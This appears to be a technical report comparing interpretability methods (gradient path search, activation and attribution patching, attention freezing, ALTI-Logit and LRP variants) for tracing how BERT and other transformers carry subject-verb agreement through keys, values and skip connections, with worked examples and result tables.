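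Their search makes the pattern more specific one step at a time:

1. Start with only the word and the score. This pattern covers every path, so its influence is the word's total influence.
2. Try each position after the first layer, and keep the one that gives the pattern the most influence.
3. Do the same for each later layer, until the pattern has one position per layer.
4. Go through the layers again and choose, for each step from one position to the next, either the skip connection or one of the eight heads.

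If a word's total influence is negative, the search looks for the most negative pattern instead. An attractor's pattern therefore shows how the attractor pushes BERT towards the wrong verb, which the most positive path can't show.

The search is greedy, so it never revisits a choice. Suppose a word's total influence is 10, of which 6 goes through position A after the first layer and 4 goes through position B. The search keeps A. If A's 6 is the sum of two paths of 3 each, and B's 4 is the sum of a path of 5 and a path of −1, the search ends with a path of 3 and misses the path of 5.

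To test the search, Lu and colleagues compared the patterns it found for 100 words with 1,000 random alternatives each. On the agreement task, the patterns of positions had more influence than an average of 999.96 of the 1,000 alternatives, and the patterns that also specify heads and skip connections had more influence than all 1,000. These results rule out a very bad search, but the search could still have missed a better pattern. A sentence of 11 tokens allows 11⁵ = 161,051 sequences of positions for each word, so 1,000 random ones cover less than 1% of them.

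Treating a whole head as one node hides the difference between keys and values, but it makes the comparison with the skip connection fairer to attention, because the alternatives to the skip connection are then eight heads instead of thousands of separate paths through single numbers.

### From the subject to head 5

Lu and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentences built from templates for each type of construction. In "the author that the guard likes [MASK] young", for example, BERT has to choose between "is" and "are". These sentences are simpler than the ones from Wikipedia, and the word after the gap doesn't indicate the subject's number. For the construction in the example, the small BERT was always right when both nouns had the same number. Its accuracy was 92% with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and 90% with a plural subject and a singular attractor.

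In Lu and colleagues' examples, the subject pushed BERT towards the correct verb and the attractor pushed it away. Plural subjects had more influence than singular ones. The subject's pattern stayed on the skip connections until the last layer, where it entered head 5. They interpret this as information about grammatical number passing directly from the subject to the output.

Part of this pattern was certain in advance, because a path still at the subject after five layers has to go through a head in the sixth to reach the mask, where the published search procedure fixes the path's end. The findings about BERT are that the strongest pattern stays at the subject for all five layers, when it could have left earlier, and that it then goes through head 5 rather than one of the other seven heads.

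Lu and colleagues base the description mainly on single sentences. In an appendix, they overlay the patterns from all the sentences of a template and report a similar result. They list a lack of quantitative analysis among the limitations of this part of their work, and they don't give the proportion of subjects whose pattern goes through head 5.

Across all their tasks, 75.4% of the heads and skip connections that the search selected for the patterns were skip connections, about three times as many as heads. This figure includes a sentiment task run on the 12-layer BERT-base, so it doesn't describe the small BERT alone.

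The architecture also limits how high this number can be. A pattern that starts at any word other than the mask must pass through at least one attention head, so in a six-layer model at most five of its six steps, or 83%, can be skip connections. At 75.4%, a six-layer pattern would have about 4.5 skip connections and 1.5 heads on average, close to the minimum of one head. But the 75.4% counts every node equally, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of BERT's information travels through skip connections.

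### "That" and other misleading words

The path for the word "that" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. After a singular subject, as in "the farmer that", its influence takes the same route as the subject's, along the skip connections and into head 5 of the last layer. After a plural subject, as in "the farmers that", its influence moves to the subject's position through head 1 of the second-to-last layer and continues from there.

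"That" can be a singular pronoun, as in "that is young", or it can introduce a clause, as it does in all of these sentences. Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT treats "that" as a pronoun when the subject is singular, where this mistaken reading leads to the correct verb. The same reading would lead to the wrong verb when the subject is plural, so BERT seems to use "that" to mark where the clause begins, which helps it identify the subject.

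This explanation of the two patterns is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. One test would be to replace "that" with "who", which can introduce the same clause but isn't a singular pronoun in the same sense. If "who" took the same two routes, the explanation would probably be wrong.

Lu and colleagues have somewhat better evidence for a similar effect with verbs. In "the author that the guards love is young", "love" is a verb, but it could also be a singular noun, as could "hate". They found that "love" and "hate" pushed BERT strongly towards the singular verb, while "like" did so less. BERT was right in 100% of the sentences with "love", 99% of those with "hate" and 82% of those with "like". Sentences with "like" accounted for more than a third of all its errors for singular subjects with plural attractors in this construction.

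The accuracies fit the patterns, which suggests that the patterns reflect something that affects BERT's answers. But with only three verbs, the match could be a coincidence. If it is real, BERT gets some of these sentences right for a bad reason, so high accuracy on the agreement task would not be enough to conclude that it follows the subject.

Attractors' paths were less consistent across sentences than subjects' paths. Lu and colleagues measured this with pattern entropy, which differs from Du and colleagues' path entropy. For each node, they took the proportion p of sentences whose pattern includes it, calculated −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and averaged the results over all nodes. A node in every pattern or in none adds 0, and a node in half of them adds the maximum, so low entropy means that a word takes the same route from sentence to sentence.

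In general, words with more influence had more consistent patterns. The subject fit this trend, with high influence and low entropy, but attractors had high influence and high entropy. Du and colleagues' finding that attractors follow a similar trend to subjects comes from averages over 670 sentences, which could hide this variation. The key may carry the most influence at nearly every attractor, or only at some with very strong paths.

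Lu and colleagues also report that BERT does better on tasks with more consistent patterns, but that comparison covers only six tasks, which differ in many other ways.

### How much the strongest pattern carries

Unlike Du and colleagues, Lu and colleagues report the share of total influence that their patterns account for, which they call concentration. They divide the influence of the patterns by the total influence of the same words, separately for words that push towards the correct answer and words that push away from it.

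| Task | Positions only, towards | Positions only, away | With heads and skips, towards | With heads and skips, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, "the author that the guard likes" | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Agreement, "the author that likes the guard" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Agreement, "the mechanic said the author" | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Agreement, "the author next to the guard" | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
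| "Himself" or "themselves" | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Sentiment (12-layer BERT) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On the language tasks, a single sequence of positions, out of roughly 161,000, typically carries about 0.3 of a word's influence. When the pattern also specifies one head or skip connection in each layer, it carries between 0.14 and 0.25, about half to two thirds as much.

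Positive and negative paths partly cancel in the total, so these numbers are not quite shares. If a word's paths had weights of 3, 2 and −4, the total would be 1, and the path with weight 3 would have a concentration of 3. A concentration of 0.3 means the pattern's influence is 0.3 times the net effect, but its share of the absolute weight could be much smaller.

Even so, the concentration changes how we should interpret the route from the subject to head 5. Only one sequence of positions stays at the subject for the first five layers and moves to the mask in the sixth. Every other sequence leaves the subject earlier, which is possible only through attention. If the sequence that stays carries about 0.3 of the subject's net influence, the remaining 0.7 moves through attention to the mask or to another word before the last layer.

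Lu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it rests on averages over many words, so the figure for subjects alone could be higher or lower. But it fits their numbers, and it means both studies could be right about the strongest route while most of the subject's influence takes other routes. More of that influence would then cross to the mask in the last layer than in any other single layer, but the earlier layers combined would carry more than the last.

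It also limits what we can learn from the 76%, which covers only the paths that are still at the subject when they reach the last layer. Influence that left the subject earlier went through the keys and values of earlier layers, where Du and colleagues found that the strongest path stayed on the skip connection. They give no numbers in the text for how the rest was divided between keys and values in those layers.

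Concentration may not carry over to other settings. In the sentiment results, a pattern with heads and skip connections had a concentration of only 0.01. Lu and colleagues think this may be because the model is larger or because sentiment involves more complex information. They changed the model and the task together, so we can't tell which matters more.

### Other models

The two studies used the same model and the same kind of task, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Their agreement about the last layer follows largely from the architecture. Their agreement about the first five layers is stronger evidence, since they used different sentences and different searches. But both searches follow a single route, and neither adds up all the influence that leaves the subject early.

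It is unclear whether larger or newer models behave the same way. Du and colleagues searched for the strongest path in only one pretrained model. Lu and colleagues measured BERT-base's accuracy on the agreement sentences but traced agreement only through the small BERT.

The constraint on the last layer would apply to any transformer that predicts from a single position, so finding it again in a larger model would add little. A more useful replication would report the split between keys and values for every type of word and leave out the mask. It would also report what proportion of the subject's influence crosses to other positions in each layer, because a model with more layers has more places for it to cross.

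## What happens when keys, values or skip connections are changed

Gradients only predict the effects of very small changes. We can measure the effect of a larger change with activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one sentence into the same place in its run on another.

Suppose the base sentence is "the albums by this band [MASK] popular" and the source sentence has "album" instead of "albums". We run BERT on the source sentence and save one head's key at "album". We then run BERT on the base sentence, replace that head's key at "albums" with the saved one, and recompute everything that follows. The effect of the key is the resulting change in the agreement score, which here compares "are" with "is".

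The worked examples in this section are original to this report.

### What each replacement isolates

| What we replace at "albums" | What can change in that layer |
|---|---|
| Key alone | How much attention each position gives to "albums" and so to the other words |
| Value alone | What the other positions receive from "albums" |
| Skip copy alone | The old representation carried forward at "albums" |
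| Whole representation | All of these, and where "albums" itself draws from |
| Whole representation, attention weights frozen | Only the content that moves through the values and the skip connection |

Freezing means saving the attention weights from the base sentence and reusing them after the replacement. We have to do this in every later layer too. Otherwise, a new value in layer 3 could alter the keys and queries of layer 4, and part of its effect would come from redirected attention. This can't happen in BERT's last layer, so replacing a value there changes only content.

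In the head with two nouns, "albums" has an attention weight of 0.7 and a value of +1, "band" has a value of −1, and the output is 0.4. The results depend on how the source sentence differs:

| Difference in the source sentence | Key alone | Value alone | Whole representation | Whole representation, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Albums" becomes singular | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| "Albums" looks less like the subject, so its weight falls to 0.3 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
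| Both | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

If the two sentences differ only in number, replacing the key has no effect in this head, even though the key directs attention to the subject. To test the key's role, we need a source sentence in which "albums" is not the subject, such as "the band with albums [MASK] popular". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *AtP* that queries can appear to have negligible effects if they don't differ between the two sentences.

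The last row shows that the effects of replacing the key and the value need not sum to the effect of replacing both. The separate effects total −2.2, but replacing both changes the output by only −1.4. Once "albums" has a singular value, both nouns have a value of −1, so the split of attention between them no longer affects the output. Freezing the attention weights therefore leaves the whole −1.4 effect in place, although replacing the key alone changes the output by −0.8. Experiments that freeze attention can thus understate the keys' influence.

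### Setting a value to zero

We could also replace the value with zeros, called value zeroing. This removes the content that "albums" supplies without changing the attention weights. In the example, the output falls by 0.7, from 0.4 to −0.3.

However, zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose the two nouns had values of 3 and 1 instead of +1 and −1, and the next step subtracted 2. The head would do the same job, because the attention weights sum to 1, so adding 2 to every value adds 2 to the output. Changing "albums" from plural to singular would still change the output by −1.4, but setting its value to zero would now change it by −2.1. BERT's value vectors include a learned constant, so this could happen there too. Replacing the value with one from another sentence avoids the problem, because the model does produce that value.

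### When the gradient predicts the effect

Attribution patching avoids running the model again for each change. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two sentences:

estimated effect = (source value − base value) · gradient

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every key, value and query in the model. Unlike the path weights that Du and colleagues compare, the estimate takes into account how much each vector differs between the two sentences.

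For the value in our example, the estimate is exact. The gradient is 0.7 and the value changes by −2, which gives −1.4. Nothing follows the head, so its output changes linearly with the value as long as the attention weights stay the same. In BERT, normalisation and a feed-forward block follow the head, so the estimate for a value would only be approximate.

The estimate can be far off for a key. In the saturated case from earlier, lowering the role of "albums" by 2.3 reduces its attention weight from 0.99 to 0.5. The output changes by −0.98, but the gradient predicts a change of only −0.09.

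The actual change averages 0.43 per unit of role, about ten times the total gradient of 0.04, so the total gradient makes this key look nearly irrelevant. The top gradient path exaggerates the key's effect instead. With the softmax in separate steps, the top key path has a weight of 1.98, more than four times the actual average.

### Keeping only the strongest patterns in BERT

For each sentence, Lu and colleagues tested their patterns by setting all nodes in every layer of BERT to zero, except those on the patterns of the words that pushed towards the correct answer. They then checked whether BERT still chose the right verb.

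| What they kept | "the author that the guard likes" | "the author that likes the guard" | "the mechanic said the author" | "the author next to the guard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One position per layer for each helpful word | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| One head or skip connection for each step between those positions | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
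| The same, with all eight heads in place of each skip connection | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Random heads and skip connections | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Keeping the right positions preserves almost all of BERT's accuracy. But when each step must also go through a single head or skip connection, accuracy falls to between 0.56 and 0.70. Guessing would give 0.50, so these patterns recover only 12% to 43% of the intact model's advantage over guessing. BERT seems to need much more than the strongest chain of heads and skip connections, which fits the earlier finding that these patterns carry only about a fifth of the influence.

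Even the high scores need careful interpretation, because Lu and colleagues used the correct answer to decide which nodes to keep. Removing the words that push the model toward the wrong answer can make the task easier. In their tests with "himself" and "themselves", keeping only the helpful positions raised accuracy from the intact model's 83% to 98%. With "himself" and "herself", it rose from 73% to 99%. The random patterns don't control for this advantage, because Lu and colleagues drew them without using the answer.

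Replacing the skip connections with attention heads reduces accuracy to near chance. Lu and colleagues conclude that skip connections directly carry important information that attention can't replace. Accuracy drops by 20 and 13 percentage points for two of the four constructions, but by only 4 and 2 points for the other two. With 1,000 sentences per construction, a 2-point difference could easily be random variation.

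We should also expect BERT to fail without its skip connections, whatever route the subject's number takes. During training, each head learned to add to the old representation, and no head had to reproduce it. Removing the skip connections therefore discards everything in that representation, including the word's identity and position.

A more specific test would replace the skip copy at "albums" with the one from the sentence with "album", leaving the keys, queries and values unchanged. If the agreement score then fell sharply, the skip copy would be carrying information about grammatical number. Lu and colleagues' test can't show whether the skip copy carries this information, and it can't separate the effects of keys and values.

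### Missed keys and queries in Pythia-12B

Researchers mainly use attribution patching because exact patching takes too long on large models. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion feed-forward units to test in the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each unit needs its own forward pass. Exact patching is practical on the small BERT because the subject has only 48 keys, 48 values and 48 queries over the six layers. Testing them all takes 144 runs per sentence, or about 96,000 for Du and colleagues' 670 sentences.

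Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching in models from the Pythia family, treating the key, value, query and output of each head at each position as separate nodes. In one test, Pythia-12B had to continue "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". They replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt for Beijing, where the answer is "China", and ranked all the nodes by their true and estimated effects.

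Attribution patching ranked many important nodes far too low, especially keys and queries. Many of these keys and queries greatly changed the attention weights when replaced. Kramár and colleagues attribute the low rankings to attention saturation, as in our example.

Their repair recomputes the softmax:

1. Put the source sentence's key or query into the head.
2. Calculate the new attention weights exactly.
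3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight.

In our saturated head, the weight on "albums" falls by 0.49 and the weight on "band" rises by 0.49. The gradients with respect to these weights are +1 and −1, so the new estimate is −0.49 − 0.49 = −0.98, which equals the true effect. In a real model the estimate would be approximate, because the last step uses a gradient to approximate everything after the attention weights. The extra computation for all keys and queries together is less than that of two forward passes.

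In the test with Barcelona, this repair removed many of the misses and accounted for most of the improvement for attention nodes. That comparison uses a single pair of prompts, although the repaired method also did well in tests on other prompts and smaller Pythia models. The results are good evidence that saturation occurs in trained models and that ordinary gradients can miss important keys. They don't show how often saturation occurs in the small BERT, or whether it affects agreement.

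Gradient estimates can also fail when effects cancel. Suppose replacing a node raises the output by 10 through the skip connections and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so the true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −10 instead of −9, the total is 0 and the node seems irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. In Pythia-12B, this identified some important feed-forward units that the plain gradient had missed.

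### Is the softmax or the rest of the network to blame?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that the main source of error is instead how the rest of the network responds to a change. They consider repairs like the one by Kramár and colleagues incomplete because these deal only with the step next to the changed node.

Their analysis starts from the next term of the approximation. If δ is the change we make and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, then:

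error of attribution patching = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

The first term measures how much the gradient changes as we move away from the starting point. H covers everything between the changed node and the output, including all later layers. Zhang and Wang calculate the term with an extra backward pass and add it to the estimate. For large changes, they split the change into several steps and repeat the calculation at each one.

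We can apply this to the saturated key:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient alone | −0.09 |
| Gradient with the second-order term | −0.30 |
| The same in five steps | −0.97 |
| Gradient with the softmax recomputed | −0.98 |
| True effect | −0.98 |

Here the second-order term is more than twice as large as the original estimate, so the calculation also gives a warning that the estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the two as a reliability score. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

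They tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. In GPT-2, on sentences in which "John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary", five steps reduced the error from 18% to 3%. One attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and a single correction moved it up to 12th.

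The correction doesn't always work this well. On the same task in Pythia-410M, one correction step raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it down to 18%. On factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, five steps only reduced the error from 52% to 41%.

Evidence against local repairs comes from comparing the second derivative of the whole network with that of the activation function at the changed component. The whole network's was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had almost no correlation. Correcting the estimates with the local derivative gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

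This is a strong argument against correcting the estimate with a feed-forward unit's own activation function, but a weaker one against recomputing the softmax. Zhang and Wang test whole attention heads and feed-forward units, and they leave the method by Kramár and colleagues out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail. A head's softmax is computed after its keys but before its output, so it can cause most of the error when we change a key but none of it when we change the output.

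Both findings can therefore be true. For a key, "the rest of the network" begins with the softmax in the same head. Recomputing the softmax should help most when its saturation is the main problem, while the second-order correction can also account for nonlinearities in later layers. To measure how much each contributes, we would need to apply both methods to the same keys and queries and compare the results with exact patching.

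Another explanation is based on how the softmax redistributes attention. According to Zhang and Wang, Edin and colleagues showed that this redistribution systematically biases gradient-based methods. It could, for example, hide an important key. Suppose "all" and "albums" each have an attention weight of 0.45 and a value of +1, while "band" has a weight of 0.10 and a value of −1. The output is 0.80. If we change the key of "albums" so that it gets no attention, "all" takes over most of its weight and the output falls by only 0.16. The same happens if we remove attention from "all" alone. If we remove attention from both, the output falls by 1.80, more than five times the sum of the separate effects.

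Exact patching would miss this too if we tested only one key at a time. The example sentence has several words that suggest a plural, so a small effect from the subject's key wouldn't prove that BERT ignores the subject.

Edin and colleagues developed a method called GIM to improve gradient-based explanations. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM did significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. But Zhang and Wang note that GIM is meant to find faithful sets of connections rather than to estimate each component's effect. Their result doesn't refute the claim about redistribution.

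### What remains when attention stays fixed

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give the broadest evidence on content and attention. They replaced the whole representation at one position and layer with one from a source sentence, then repeated the experiment with all later attention weights frozen. Their tests covered six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-1b, and 78 tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, sentiment and factual recall.

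With attention frozen, the replacements kept 90% of their total effect, summed over 18,221 combinations of position, layer, model and task. So in these models, changing a representation affected the answer mostly through content that moved along existing attention patterns.

This doesn't conflict with the 76% that Du and colleagues report for keys, because that figure reflects how sensitive the score is to the keys, not how much the keys differ between sentences.

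The 0.90 also doesn't show that values carry 90% of the effect, because freezing attention leaves the skip connections and feed-forward blocks working and keeps the attention that the model had already directed to the right words. It doesn't show that attention weights matter little everywhere either, because the sum includes replacements at the position where the model makes its prediction. After the last layer, for example, no attention remains to freeze, so a replacement at that position keeps its whole effect. These cases raise the total without showing how information reached that position.

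Tanyel and Ayvaz got quite different results when they replaced only part of a representation. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the representation so that replacing the part along that direction pushes the model towards the source sentence's answer. Replacing this part had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole representation at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations. Freezing attention removed 39% of the partial replacement's summed effect.

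In the head with two nouns, replacing part of a representation can redirect attention even when replacing all of it doesn't. Each representation has a role entry, which the key copies, and a number entry, which the value copies. Changing "albums" to "album" lowers the number entry by 2 and leaves the role entry unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. Replacing only the part along a direction that mixes the two entries equally lowers both by 1. The weight on "albums" then falls from 0.7 to 0.24, and the output falls from 0.4 to −0.76. With attention frozen, the output would fall only to −0.3, so about 40% of the change comes from redirected attention.

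In one example, a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole representation of the verb "cherished" at layer 10 had 0.09 times the effect of replacing the entire input. The trained direction had 0.86 times the effect of replacing the entire input, but only 0.09 times with attention frozen. The model could respond strongly to a change in attention that its own representations hardly produced.

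Tanyel and Ayvaz report agreement results separately only for these trained directions. Freezing attention typically removed between 0.16 and 0.26 of the effect on agreement, depending on the model. It removed between 0.57 and 0.72 on two other kinds of grammatical task, one in which a word like "any" needs a negative word like "no", and one in which a word like "what" stands for a missing phrase later in the sentence. Trained directions seem to exaggerate the role of attention, so the share of the agreement effect that depends on redirected attention may be even smaller when the whole representation changes.

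This suggests that the subject's number mostly reaches the verb as content. Several of the agreement tasks change the subject's number but not its role, so they are a good test of how number reaches the verb. They don't measure how much the keys help the model find the subject. The six models are also causal language models, and BERT may use keys and values differently.

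## What other attribution methods say about the same routes

Patching changes the activations along a route to measure its influence, while the top gradient path considers only the strongest chain through it. Other methods leave the model's activations unchanged and add up everything that passes through the route, using derivatives, vector lengths or shares of the final score, depending on the method.

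The worked examples in this section are original to this report.

### Total gradients in decoder models

The total gradient at a representation entering attention is exactly the sum of its query, key and value parts. Chen, Lin and Yao measured these parts in causal (decoder) models. They trained three models of about 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters on web text, and also studied pretrained Qwen, Llama and GLM models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

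They took the gradient of the training loss over a large batch (512 sequences of 2,048 tokens for the pretrained models) and averaged the lengths of its query, key and value parts over the layers. The key and value gradients both spiked at the first token, where the value gradient was several times longer than the key gradient, then dropped and stayed fairly flat. The query gradient was flat except at the first token, where, by the formulas, it is always zero.

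This measurement has little in common with the 76% that Du and colleagues report for keys in BERT, although the two results look opposite. The training loss adds up the errors of every prediction in the text, while the agreement score concerns one verb. Suppose each of 2,000 later positions gives the first token an attention weight of 0.5, while a subject gets 0.5 from the verb's position and 0.001 from each of 1,000 others. The total weight is then 1,000 for the first token and 1.5 for the subject. If all these positions passed back the same gradient, the value gradient would be about 670 times as large at the first token, although the verb's position attends equally to both.

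The loss also gives little weight to predictions the model already gets right. If the correct word has probability 0.99, the loss changes by only about 0.01 per unit of that word's logit. The agreement score changes by 1 per unit of the logit of "have", however confident the model is.

Another problem is that Chen, Lin and Yao averaged the gradients across all the sequences before measuring the gradients' length. The first token is in the same place in every sequence, so its gradients can build up, but subjects occur in different places, so at any one position their gradients mix with those of verbs, commas and other tokens.

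The measurement suits its purpose of explaining why models develop unusually large activations at the first token. When Chen, Lin and Yao weakened the value gradient during training, without changing the forward computation, those activations shrank. The value gradient therefore affects how the weights develop, but we can't infer from this how a subject affects its verb.

They also compared the gradient's length before and after attention adds its part to the skip connection's, and it usually changed very little. But an attention gradient 30% as long as the skip gradient, and at right angles to it, would increase the total length by only 4%, so a small change doesn't show that the skip connection carries nearly everything. The length of the attention part relative to the skip part would be more informative. It equals the product of two other ratios that they plot separately.

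### How much of a representation is copied

A gradient measures how the output would respond to a change in a value, not how much that value contributes now. For example, the first token's value gradient is large, but Chen, Lin and Yao found that its value vector is usually much shorter than those of the tokens just after it, so the many positions that attend to it receive little content.

Forward decompositions compare the length of each value vector, multiplied by its attention weight, with the length of the old representation that the skip connection adds. According to Jantsch and colleagues, this line of work started in 2020, when Goro Kobayashi's group weighted attention by the lengths of the value vectors.

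*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to the skip connection and layer normalisation. It found that mixing information between tokens affects the representations less than researchers had assumed. The paper suggests that this is why models often still work without their learned attention patterns.

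This fits the finding that the strongest paths in BERT stay on the skip connections for five layers. But the vector a skip connection copies may be long and still have no effect on the prediction. Suppose the old representation is (10, 0), attention adds (0, 1), and the agreement score depends only on the second entry. The skip connection then supplies 91% of the combined length but contributes nothing to the score. In BERT's last layer, the old representation at "albums" may also be long, but nothing at that position can reach the mask any longer.

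The copied vector can also matter because layer normalisation divides the sum of that vector and attention's output by its spread. A longer copied vector therefore leaves a smaller share for attention's output. In earlier layers, the copy also preserves information that later heads may use.

Information Flow Routes, a later method by Ferrando and Voita, also relies on length, which it measures as the sum of a vector's absolute entries. It rates each part of a sum by taking the length of the whole sum, subtracting the length of the sum without that part, and setting negative results to zero. In the example above, the whole sum is (10, 1), which has a length of 11. The skip connection gets 11 − 1 = 10 and attention gets 11 − 10 = 1, although attention supplies the whole score.

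The method also gives the same result whichever predicted word we ask about, so it can't separate evidence for "have" from evidence for "has". Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested it on prompts with three different names. It gave one name 7.2% of the credit for predicting that same name, and also 7.2% for predicting one of the others.

The remedy is to measure each part along the direction that raises the score. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, do this with a method called ALTI-Logit:

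1. Write the final vector as a sum of the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks.
2. Calculate how much each output adds to the logit.
3. Divide each attention block's share among the positions it read from, with the attention weights held constant.
4. Trace these shares back to the input words through the earlier layers.

They report that ALTI-Logit matched the linguistic evidence better than gradients did, especially on agreement, where the subject can be far from the verb. However, in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that this test wrongly treated the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when that noun belonged to another verb. After they corrected this, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. They did not adapt the method to BERT, because BERT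 normalises after attention and the algorithm would need substantial redesign.

Length can still be a useful rough guide. Jantsch and colleagues ranked the heads and feed-forward units of Llama-3.1-8B in several ways, then measured how far removing the top-ranked parts lowered the right answer's probability and how much of that probability remained with only those parts. On factual questions, ranking by length had a combined score of 67, compared with 8 for a random ranking and 124 for their own method. Ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 93. On sentences that should end with one of two names, this activation-size ranking again scored 93, compared with 87 for their method.

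### Should keys and queries get credit?

The third group of methods divides the score itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and passes it back through the model as credit. Where terms are added, each gets credit in proportion to what it supplied. If the skip connection supplied 3 and attention supplied 1, the skip connection gets three quarters of the credit.

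This rule can't divide the product of an attention weight and a value, because neither supplies a separate part. There are two main proposals:

- Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the attention weight as a constant, so all the credit goes to the value. Later papers call this CP-LRP.
- Achtibat and colleagues (2024) give half to the value and half to the attention weight, then pass the second half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. They call this AttnLRP.

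The case for holding attention weights fixed is that a head's output is then a sum with one term for each word, so all the credit can be divided among the words. This doesn't work for the softmax because, as Arras and colleagues explain, its outputs can be above zero even when all its inputs are zero, so some of the credit belongs to no input.

The objection to CP-LRP is that it gives keys no credit, even though a key can determine which noun the model attends to. Achtibat and colleagues accept that AttnLRP loses some credit at the softmax, and treat this loss like the credit absorbed by any other bias term.

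The loss can be substantial. Jantsch and colleagues, who handle the softmax in the same way, measured a loss of about 2.3% per layer. At the input words, the sum of the credit had an error of 0.73, where 0 means it matches the target exactly. Multiplying ordinary gradients by the inputs gave a larger error of 1.01.

Arras and colleagues prove that both versions of LRP are modified gradients multiplied by the input. CP-LRP blocks the gradient at the attention weights, while AttnLRP halves it at every product. Within one head, the gradient passes through one product to reach the value and two to reach the key or query, because the key and query are first multiplied together. AttnLRP therefore reduces the value's gradient to a half and the key's and query's gradients to a quarter each.

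We can apply both rules to the earlier two-noun head, which has attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and an output of 0.4. The weights determine that the role of "albums" is 0.42 higher than that of "band", but not the value of either role, so the table gives two cases.

| Credit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, roles 0.42 and 0 | AttnLRP, roles 1.42 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of "albums" | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
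| Value of "band" | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Key of "albums" | 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Key of "band" | 0 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Query | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The last two columns describe the same attention weights and output. Raising both roles by 1 doesn't change the softmax, but it more than triples the credit for the key of "albums". The total for all keys stays at 0.09. AttnLRP's credit for a single word's key can therefore depend on something that has no effect on the prediction.

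Newer methods also fix each route's share of the credit in advance. Jantsch and colleagues give the value a weight of 0.5 and the key and query 0.25 each, the same fractions as in AttnLRP. UNPACK, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, gives each a third. When these methods credit the value more than the key, or equally, the result partly reflects the preset weights.

### What the comparisons found

Arras and colleagues tested which rule gives better explanations of subject-verb agreement, using about 29,000 natural sentences from the collections of Linzen and Goldberg. They divided the difference between the logits of the two verb forms among the tokens and checked whether the subject received the most credit. The table gives the proportion of sentences in which the subject was among the two tokens with the most credit, counting only sentences where the model chose the right verb form.

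| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Length of the gradient | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | – | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | – | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.867 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.885 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.690 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.614 | 0.241 |

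Giving credit to keys and queries helped in BERT and Llama but hurt slightly in GPT-2. The best method in GPT-2 was ALTI-Logit, which gives them no credit because it holds attention fixed. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain why the model families differ so much.

The BERT results, the most relevant here, suggest that the key and query routes carry useful information about which word is the subject. But AttnLRP also halves the credit that goes through the values, which makes the skip connections count for more, and that alone might change the ranking of the words. Arras and colleagues don't include a version that halved the values' credit and discarded the other half, which would separate the two effects.

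The test also assumes that the model relies on the subject. If BERT chose "have" because of "all" or "their", a method that correctly identified those words would lose points.

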